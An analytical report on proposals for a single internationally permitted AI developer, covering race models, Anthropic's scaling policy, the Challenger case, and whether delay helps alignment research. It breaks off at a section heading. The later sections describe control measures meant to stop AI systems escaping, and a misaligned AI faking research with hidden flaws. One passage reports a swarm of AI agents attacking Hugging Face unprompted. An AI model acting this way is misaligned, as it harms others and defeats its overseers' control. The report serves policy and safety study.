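# Should a sole permitted developer of advanced AI go slowly?

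## What a sole permitted developer is, and what slowness means

A sole permitted developer of advanced AI (from here on, the sole developer) is a proposed institution that would be legally allowed to build AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power, while governments banned everyone else in the world from doing so. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions since 2023, most of them international bodies that states would found by treaty. Supporters expect such a developer to go slowly, because it would have no lawful rivals, and to let safety research get ahead of the technology. Critics answer that going slowly would give lawbreakers time to overtake it, exhaust the patience of the governments behind it, and delay the protection that advanced AI could provide.

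As of October 2026, there is no sole permitted developer of advanced AI, and several companies are still competing to build the most capable systems. RAND's *Stability*, a summary of the research institute's work on conflict between great powers over AI, describes competition between states as a defining feature of the field, in addition to the rivalry between labs. Evidence about how a sole developer would behave is therefore mostly indirect, and it may stay that way. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that merging all the companies into one laboratory is probably unrealistic, and that the version politicians might fund, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, would do little for safety.

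In this report, capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations it uses, and a stock of hardware in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Regulators like to use compute as a yardstick because inspectors can find chips. But algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods, lets the same compute produce a more capable system, so any limit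 set in FLOP becomes less effective over time.

David Wood's post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), on his blog dw2, sorts the options by how many organisations may lawfully work towards superintelligence: many, with an appeal to each to be careful; just one; or none until someone has shown how to do it safely. The strictest version of the last option also halts every general improvement in AI. The argument Wood reports for choosing exactly one is that a pause will not last, because hardware and methods improve and more groups become able to build superintelligence, so a carefully picked team had better get there first. If the ban on other developers weakens with time, a sole developer that takes too long loses its reason for existing. Wood would begin with a pause, and hand the work to a single body only if the science of predicting what AI systems will do goes well.

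### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe the plainest version of a sole permitted developer in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which was chosen with the leading models of 2023 in mind and would be lowered as methods improve. Governments would enforce the limit first through cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, and later by controlling the supply of specialised chips. In a two-step variant, training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face reporting duties and audits by national authorities, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Narrow systems, such as those that read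 medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal for everyone.

MAGIC's mandate puts safety before speed. Its staff would start with systems about as capable as existing ones (the example in 2023 was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model) and look for versions they can prove safe. Only then would they move slowly to greater capabilities, and without proof they would stop. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safety research may itself go slowly, and that centralised, secretive research may be less inventive than the work of many separate groups. To address this, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though the network would be harder to secure. They set aside political feasibility, which is a major omission because the plan depends on every major government enforcing a ban.

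A year later Miotti was the lead author of *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, which this time set the delay at 20 years. In the first phase, countries would pass laws strict enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for that long. Wood's list of the main proposals includes bans on AI that can break out of its computing environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed, a duty to justify a system's safety before deploying it, and licences for training, compute and applications. The second phase would create international institutions strong enough to withstand rivalry between states and rogue development. Scientists would wait until after that to lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control, including ways of measuring intelligence.

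The plan's international laboratory is called GUARD. One reader of the announcement took the core idea to be a Manhattan Project for AI combined with a ban on competitors, and proposed that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions as companies do, because revenue would make it more productive. Revenue would also give a laboratory without rivals a commercial reason to hurry. The word "anyone" in the plan's summary suggests that the 20-year bar covers GUARD too. If so, GUARD would have to wait out the 20 years as well, whereas MAGIC may go as far as its proofs allow as soon as it has them.

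William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes the most concrete of the three designs and the one that requires the least delay. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes the design and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries on which the chip industry depends (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Others, including China, could join. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's,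 and would have to accept oversight to verify that they are not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

MacAskill wants at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, which he defines as AI that does essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. One of his reasons is that a developer without rivals could use the "breathing space" to slow down during an intelligence explosion, when being able to stop for even a few months at a time might be very valuable. One of his arguments for slowing down then is that much more labour will be available for safety once AI systems can do research, so the pauses worth having are the ones after that point. The arrangement is provisional, and its members would have to settle on a permanent one within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

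The voting rules also affect the project's pace. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone, but choosing the contractor or deploying a model would take two-thirds. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, bringing the founding group to 67 per cent. If one founder dissented, the rest would need votes from later members. MacAskill counts bureaucracy among his main worries, and the overview of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives bureaucracy as one reason for letting other countries influence only a small number of decisions. He has also become more hesitant about the project as a whole, because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

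### A slow plan with no monopoly

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a forecast of AI catastrophe, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for going slowly that does not involve a sole developer. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), called it a wish list and not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project does not think anyone can prevent superintelligence permanently, only that people can slow it down until the world is ready.

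The two governments agree on a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, and several companies keep building AI under a shared limit that changes over time. Rodriguez and Cox, in a programme about the scenario, describe a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible. The economy still grows quickly in their account, "roughly doubling every year". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan's makers expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want to slow down only as far as this lets alignment research outpace AI research in general. The scenario also includes a longer option, Plan S, which one commenter said would try to gain more than 25 years. A member of the project conceded in the same discussion that Plan S might even be better.

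Plan A is relevant to how slowly development might go and what people could do with ten years. It provides no evidence about monopoly, because the companies in it still have rivals.

### Three ways of being slow

These proposed delays range from a few months to a generation, but all are deliberate. A sole developer can also be slow without intending to be. It is slow by choice when its leaders hold back from a step they could take, usually because they want to learn something first. It is slow through institutional failure when it wants to take a step but cannot, because its members are quarrelling, its budget is late or its good engineers have left. It is slow in releasing when it has finished a system that nobody outside the laboratory may use.

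A sole developer could start its next large training run six months late for different reasons. Tests on the current system might reveal behaviour that the staff cannot explain, so the director postpones the run and the alignment researchers spend the six months finding the cause. Or the member states might fail to assemble two-thirds of the votes to choose a contractor, and the alignment researchers spend the six months waiting for a decision about who will employ them. The delay looks the same from outside, and an illicit competitor gains six months in both cases, but only the first delay improves safety.

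Slow release can protect the public from misuse, but it leaves most of the transition risk in place and withholds the system's benefits. Transition risk is the chance of catastrophe from building a new kind of AI, and a developer incurs it by building the system, whether or not a release follows. The system might escape, or thieves might copy it, before anyone outside has used it. Even so, the designs include slow release. MAGIC would check every scientific result for danger before publishing it. It would even screen its safety research, because a method for getting the same performance out of smaller, more transparent models could make the largest existing models far more capable if it leaked. MacAskill's two-thirds vote applies to deployment too.

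The case for slowness requires slowing capabilities without slowing safety research, a distinction that many loose arguments miss. To use invented numbers, if dangerous capabilities are eight years away at present rates and the alignment methods to handle them are twelve years away, the methods will be four years late. If a cautious bureaucracy halves the speed of everything, the figures become 16 and 24, and the methods will be eight years late. If it halves only the speed of capabilities, the figures become 16 and 12, and the methods will be ready four years early. The outcome depends on the ratio between the two speeds. Hausenloy and colleagues' admission about centralised research is awkward for this reason, because the secrecy that protects MAGIC's monopoly could slow the safety research that the monopoly is meant to favour.

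A developer can also be selective about which capabilities it advances. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that an international project limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, "slow" would describe only some of a sole developer's work.

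### The case for slowness

The argument that a sole developer should go slowly rests on five premises.

1. Haste comes from rivalry. AI companies hurry because a competitor may get there first, so a developer without competitors can afford to take care.
2. Time gained becomes safety. Alignment researchers use the extra months or years to solve problems that would otherwise have caught them unprepared.
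3. The monopoly holds. Nobody who breaks the ban, or stands outside the agreement, overtakes the sole developer.
4. Governments keep supporting it. They go on funding the developer and enforcing the ban for as long as the slow programme lasts.
5. Waiting costs less than it saves. The catastrophes that care prevents outweigh what the world loses in the meantime.

The legal route is development by the sole developer. An illicit competitor is a state, company or group that builds advanced AI in breach of the ban or outside the agreement, and a covert project is a hidden illicit competitor. The sole developer's lead is the time an illicit competitor would need to reach the developer's present capabilities. The developer can stop for six months and still be ahead if its lead is three years, but not if its lead is four months. Covert projects make the lead hard to calculate because the developer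 may not know what its competitors have built.

While the ban lasts, chips and known methods that nobody can lawfully combine may accumulate. If political support fails and the ban ends, developers could use this overhang at once. A slow programme that collapses in its fifteenth year could therefore end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

The harm from waiting depends on background risk, the chance per year of catastrophe from sources other than the new AI. This risk accumulates during a delay, but much of it would exist with or without advanced AI. Only the part that advanced AI would have removed, for instance by protecting against cyberattacks or pandemics, counts against delay.

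The premises are not equally essential. If the developer has reasons to hurry besides rivalry, slowness may still be wise, but someone will have to impose it. If extra time produces no safety, delay only postpones the danger. If the monopoly fails, the result is worse, because each month of restraint will have shortened the careful developer's lead over a careless one. Even if the four premises about rivalry, safety, monopoly and support are all true, the losses from going slowly could still exceed the losses it prevents.

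Whether each premise is true also depends on the length of the delay. MacAskill's pauses require a ban to hold and governments to stay loyal for some months at a critical time. ControlAI's plan requires both for 20 years, through perhaps five American presidential terms, and requires alignment researchers to still have useful work to do near the end of that period.

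## Whether a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a well-known mathematical version of the premise that haste comes from rivalry. It models several teams competing to build the first true AI, and assumes that this AI would be so powerful that every team would badly want to finish first and would skimp on precautions if necessary.

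### Two teams and one

Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

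A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher a team's enmity, the more risk it will accept to keep the others from winning.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If both teams choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.54, despite a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and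 both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had kept to full safety.

If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Rivals do not always cut corners, however, and two teams both go back to full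 safety if the enmity between them is halved, or if μ is doubled so that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse a team on its own, and their formula does not apply to one because it includes the gain from overtaking a rival. Under the model's rules, however, a lone team wins whatever its score, so its expected payoff equals its safety level, s. Reducing safety from 1 to 0.9 therefore lowers its expected payoff from 1 to 0.9, with no benefit in return.

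Reducing many teams to a few is less clearly helpful than reducing them to one. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 4 and enmity is one half, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. It is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to change the number of competitors.

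If every developer's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. At full enmity, which is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of the possible precautions. For a sole permitted developer, the runner-up would be the nearest illicit competitor.

### What the lone team's caution depends on

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model is a static game, in which the teams choose once and a success is worth the same whenever it comes. A lone team therefore loses nothing by taking fifty years. The assumption that delay doesn't matter is the most important one behind the team's caution, but relaxing it weakens the conclusion less than one might expect. Suppose that the value of success falls steadily with the time that precautions take, and that full safety would reduce it by 30 per cent. A lone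 team still does best at full safety, with a payoff of 0.7, compared with 0.66 at a safety level of 0.9. It chooses less than full safety only if full safety would reduce the value of success by more than half. If the reduction would be 80 per cent, the team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.6, and the chance of disaster is more than one in three.

Losing over half the value of advanced AI to delay would be extreme for humanity as a whole, but not for a minister who faces an election in two years or a director who will retire before the careful version is ready. The model assumes that a team has a single set of interests and bears the whole loss from a disaster. The people who run a real project would suffer no more from a global disaster than anyone else, but they would get much more than their share of the credit for success.

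The model also assumes that precautions have no drawback except putting a team behind in the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a different race, in which teams sell products along the way, safe teams pay for precautions in every round, and unsafe teams lose a round's income if caught. The paper's formulas are for several teams, but they can be extended to one. If the market is worth 100 a round and precautions cost 10, a monopolist makes more money by taking them only if its chance of being caught without them is above 10%. This calculation leaves out the harm from a disaster, which might be reason enough to take care. Still, a monopolist that nobody inspects can save money by skipping safety work.

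Finally, the lone team knows exactly how much risk it is running and can choose to run none, but no AI developer is in that position. A director who believes the chance of disaster is 1 per cent when it is really 30 per cent will see little reason to wait, even without rivals.

### How rivals affect a real company

The clearest written evidence that competition limits caution comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company's original safety policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, makes delay depend on other companies. It commits Anthropic to delay if the company has or will soon have a "highly capable" model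 and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. A highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".

This is close to the race model's rule for a leader whose margin everyone can see. Anthropic also justifies its policy by pointing to competition. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admitted in the policy that the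 situation it feared had not yet arisen, and a company with products to sell would find the argument about rivals convenient even if they were not its real reason. But if the policy states Anthropic's real reasons, a developer with no rivals would always meet the condition under which Anthropic promises to wait.

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens such risks.

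Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step of Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That step slows the company little, and Anthropic took it alone. The second step limits the speed of progress, which would slow Anthropic much more, and it requires coordination among companies in democratic countries. The third step involves agreements with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit from a rule that holds everyone to a common pace, so Amodei's essay is weaker evidence about what drives haste than a decision that required a sacrifice from his company would be.

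There has since been one such decision. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and presented the delay as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to do the same. Competition evidently leaves a leading company some room to slow down, perhaps enough for the shortest of the pauses MacAskill has in mind, but far too little for ControlAI's 20 years.

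Recent theory also suggests that rivals need not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's proposal, models two firms that can each choose any speed, from a full stop to a flat-out race, and change it at any time. Pacing becomes more likely when the hazard is higher, safety research progresses faster, or the firms care more about the future. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. But racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can.

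*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game in which two teams that always work safely expect 59 points each. A team that always cuts corners while the other works safely expects 121.6 points, provided it avoids disaster. Both teams working safely is therefore a stable outcome only if cutting corners leads to disaster at least 51.5 per cent of the time. Above 92.1 per cent, it is the only stable outcome. A monopoly would be most useful below these levels, where the danger is serious for the world but too small to make competitors hold back on their own.

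### Haste without a rival

A sole developer would depend on governments that pay for it and want something in return. Even without a competitor, the 2045 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty could act as a deadline for a founder that wanted AGI before the arrangement came up for renegotiation. The people in charge would also have their own ambitions, since few people who devote their working lives to building the first AGI would be indifferent to whether it arrived in their time.

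Some of a sole developer's reasons to hurry would be humane. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago, and that he feels the urgency personally. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A director with the same history and beliefs would feel the same urgency while running a monopoly.

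A sole developer might also hurry because it fears a covert project, but in one extension of the race model, a vague suspicion is a bad reason to do so. Suppose the developer suspects that a single covert project exists with the same prospects as its own, and that each side thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. With μ at 1, the covert project, which knows it has a competitor, lowers its safety to about 0.8. The sole developer still does best at full safety unless it thinks the chance that the project exists is above roughly two in three. Below that, cutting corners mostly adds risk in the cases where there is no competitor. The threshold is lower if risk-taking counts for more, and the calculation assumes that the developer weighs probabilities calmly.

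A sole developer may still hurry if it wrongly believes a rival is close. Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still has one. If a sole developer adopted the same clause, a false intelligence report about a rival could end its pause.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle programme before the loss of *Challenger* is a useful case of an organisation under schedule pressure with no direct competitor. NASA was the only American agency that flew astronauts, and no other country had a reusable spacecraft in service. On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

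The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to the pressures on the shuttle system. NASA began launching more often when the test flights ended in 1982. Under one early plan, it would eventually fly a mission every week. NASA revised this down several times, but in 1985 it still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It had not provided the resources for such a schedule, and the nine missions it flew in 1985 already strained its capabilities.

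The pressure came from Congress and the White House as well as from within NASA. Both expected a reliable schedule and internationally competitive flight costs. NASA did have some competition, because Europe's Ariane rocket was also launching satellites for paying customers. But losing a satellite contract is a commercial setback, much less serious than losing the all-or-nothing race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Being the only provider may even have increased the pressure, because customers who cannot go elsewhere have a strong reason to complain about delays.

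The accident began with a faulty joint in the solid rocket boosters. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Thiokol initially advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but its management reversed that advice while its engineers kept objecting. The Commission found that the people who made the final decision knew about neither the written advice nor the engineers' objections, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

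NASA's managers thought they had a higher level of safety than they did. They did not choose a low level in order to win, as a developer in the race model might. The Commission described an overambitious schedule and a decision made in ignorance. The schedule plausibly made bad news unwelcome, but those findings alone do not prove that it caused the ignorance. A single accident also cannot show how often organisations without rivals are hasty, but it does refute the strong form of the premise, that an organisation with no competitor will take whatever time it needs.

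### A national monopoly

If a country gave one project a monopoly within its borders, the race between its companies would end, but a race between countries could continue. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects that if the American government brought AGI development under its direct control, the main goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries. This goal already has political support. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to racing to AGI.

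Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, think that centralising development might reduce racing among Western developers, but they are unsure how it would affect the race with China. A faster American project could widen its lead and so have less need to race, but it could also alarm China into speeding up, which would cancel the advantage. Both possibilities are consistent with the race model, in which a leader is safer when its margin is wider and less safe when enmity is greater.

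Even Amodei (2026), who wants to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete pause is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. If China stayed out of MacAskill's international project, the project would not have a real monopoly and could face much the same pressure as a national one. MAGIC, with its worldwide ban, comes closest to the lone team in the model, but it is also the hardest of the designs to bring about.

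### What rivals are good for

Competition may also make developers safer. When there are several, outsiders can compare their precautions, and each has an incentive to notice the others' failures. Amodei calls the good version of this competition a "race to the top", in which one company publishes a safety method and others adopt it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures.

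Anthropic's policy includes two promises that depend on its competitors' safety measures. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's and would be no harder for Anthropic to implement, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to do at least as well, and to delay until it can. A sole developer could not make either promise, because it would have nobody to match. Rivals also have a reason to draw attention to each other's accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the head of a rival company cited the incident as a warning to the whole industry. If a monopoly had a similar accident, nobody able to understand it would have a commercial reason to publicise it.

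The benefits of comparing developers depend on how high a standard the best one sets. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. He believes the best current practice is still far below what is necessary. If so, bringing other developers up to it does little to make up for the extra speed.

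In an analysis published by Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether one project would be better overall than several, but tentatively opposed centralising because it would concentrate power. That objection would apply to a slow monopoly as well as a fast one. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about than to make a single project more likely.

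### Whether internal checks can take their place

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case they do. Several would do some of what rivals and critics do now. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. They would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause. Staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency stop, and work could move to the next stage only after somebody had made a positive case that it was safe. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. The project would also have an internal audit body and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe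 at each checkpoint.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that alerts the American president to intelligence about grave threats. In its first year, the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. For disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints instead of just recording them, where a representative speaks for the person complaining so that they can stay anonymous.

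A dissent channel like this might have saved *Challenger* by carrying the engineers' objections past the managers who had overruled them. Fast messages alone probably would not have, because NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint was unacceptable and had played the problem down in briefings as it grew worse. Warnings do little good if the people who receive them are committed to a schedule, so the board's power to refuse matters more than any of the reporting rules. That power depends on the board's independence. If the governments that want early results also appoint the board's members and set its budget, they can replace members who refuse too often.

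Outside evaluators working inside the developer would help with this, even without a rival. Amodei compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have so far not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. A sole developer would have no lawful competitors to keep trade secrets from, but it would have to guard against theft by illicit ones and could use security as an excuse to keep evaluators out.

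Comparison with other developers is harder to replace. An internal team can estimate the chance of catastrophe, but if its methods are wrong, there is no second developer whose different estimate would lead people to question them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each line of alignment research its own team. MAGIC's network of laboratories would go further, because the laboratories could look for faults in each other's systems. This would work best if they earned funding for finding faults rather than for adding capabilities. Otherwise they would race each other within the monopoly, which was supposed to end such a race.

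## Whether extra time lets alignment research get ahead

A sole developer that resists every pressure to hurry will still gain nothing from the delay unless alignment researchers make progress in the meantime. Nick Bostrom, who helped create the race model, named the underlying idea differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive, not only their dates. Suppose a method for making a dangerous virus will become public in 2030 and a vaccine will follow in 2032. Delaying both by ten years would still leave two years without protection, but delaying only the method by three years would make the vaccine available first.

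The aim is to have alignment methods for each level of capability before anyone builds systems at that level. But alignment researchers study AI systems, and some of their work may be impossible until more capable systems exist. Slowing capability development therefore helps only as far as alignment research can advance without those systems.

### How much alignment research needs better models

In the earlier example with invented numbers, dangerous capabilities were eight years away and the alignment methods to handle them were twelve years away. Suppose researchers can do part of the alignment work with existing models but need more capable ones for the rest. If the developer slows down, the first part continues at its usual speed, while the second slows exactly as much as capabilities do. If researchers finish one part before starting the other, the results are as follows.

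| Share of alignment work that needs better models | Capabilities at full speed | At half speed | At one third speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years late | 4 years early | 12 years early |
| Half | 4 years late | 2 years late | Just in time |
| All | 4 years late | 8 years late | 12 years late |

If half the alignment work needs better models, halving the speed of capabilities research means dangerous capabilities arrive in 16 years instead of eight. Researchers still finish the independent half in six years, but the other half takes 12 years instead of six, so they finish two years late instead of four. If more than two thirds of the work needs better models, slowing down makes researchers finish even later relative to dangerous capabilities. That part of the work would take over eight years even at full speed, and slowing down lengthens both timelines in the same proportion, which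 widens the gap between them.

Nobody knows what share of alignment research needs better models. One person who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks the most valuable work doesn't need them. The commenter meant the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and of the researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. According to the commenter, computing power is basically useless for this work and will probably remain so for a few more decades. If that is right, a ban on large training runs would not hinder them. It is much less clear that their work will produce methods that apply to the systems companies are building.

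Many alignment experiments need capable models, but existing ones are capable enough. A developer that stopped today would keep its models, and its researchers could go on looking for the causes of bad behaviour in them for years. But some kinds of bad behaviour may not exist yet. If a model loses track of its plans after a day, researchers can learn only so much from it about how a system might carry out a deception over several weeks. In the worst case, the methods that work on each generation fail on the next, and researchers find out only after somebody has built it. In that case, a pause would let them finish their work on the current generation and do little else.

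Better models could also help by doing the research themselves, which the table leaves out. Suppose that AI systems able to do alignment research will arrive in five years and make it go four times as fast, that dangerous systems will arrive three years after that, and that the whole problem would take today's researchers 40 years. Without a pause, human and AI researchers together complete 17 of those 40 years' worth of work before dangerous systems arrive. A ten-year pause that starts today raises the total to 27. If the pause starts when the AI researchers arrive, the total is 57, which is more than enough.

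### Whether to stop early or late

Plan A and MacAskill's case for saving pauses until AI can do research both depend on a calculation like this one. MIRI's researchers would stop much earlier. They want an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

The main disagreement is about whether the fourfold speed-up is possible. People who favour an early halt tend to think that an AI system able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust with them. On this view, a weaker system could do the easy parts, but the hard parts would take as long as before. People who favour a later pause think there is a range of capability in which systems can do important research and people can still control them.

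Governments that managed to stop AI development for 30 years could, in principle, also insist on a slow pace afterwards, so an early halt does not commit anyone to a rush at the end. But if the ban can last only a limited time, an early halt leaves less of that time for going slowly later. If governments will enforce the ban for 15 years and the developer spends the first ten waiting, only five are left for the period when MacAskill expects time to be most valuable.

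Extra time could also reduce the danger without any progress in alignment. A participant in the discussion of Plan A found it fairly plausible that the world would make as much progress towards democracy and peace in the next hundred years as Europe has made since 1926. If the great powers were by then as friendly as France and Germany are now, this participant would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development. A developer with a 20-year mandate cannot count on that much improvement.

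### Pausing at the level of top human experts

In the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, companies improve their AI systems until the mid-2030s, then stop at about the level of the most gifted people. They spend roughly the next ten years using these systems to solve alignment, but the scenario also has AI taking over some powers of government in about 2040, which would leave only half as long. Billions of copies work on the problem, and once people can trust them to do honest research, the copies can contribute tens of billions of researcher-years.

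Alexander thinks that today's alignment methods, which mostly work on today's models, might mostly work on systems not far beyond them. The plan does not assume that they will, so it relies on what researchers call control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries. The systems run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and refer anything suspicious to human monitors, who can also read the models' written reasoning. Researchers deliberately create some misaligned systems under strict conditions to check that none can escape by hacking or by persuading people.

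None of these controls would hold a superintelligence, as Alexander accepts, which is why the companies stop where they do. Control also doesn't by itself make a system's research honest. A misaligned system could propose an alignment method with a hidden flaw, and people who relied on it would build the flaw into the next system. The first task in the pause is therefore to get the systems to do good alignment research without faking it, using whatever help they can give before then. This is probably the weakest step in the plan, because people have to recognise when the research has become trustworthy while they still have reason to distrust the systems.

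A sceptic in the discussion doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years alongside millions of human-level AI systems. The sceptic thought effective control would require going back to models that predate reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if control fails before AI reaches the level of top experts, the companies should pause at whatever lower level of capability control works at, and that they should pause for longer if alignment takes more than a couple of years to solve.

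The first fallback is safer, but it gives up some of the research help that was the reason for waiting. It may well be necessary, because OpenAI did not prevent its own agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was competing with other companies at the time, and a developer without rivals could accept tighter restrictions. But a sole developer would have no other companies' models to use as monitors, and its own might share the flaws of the systems they monitored. MAGIC's separate laboratories could reduce this problem if each trained its own models.

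### What automated researchers can already do

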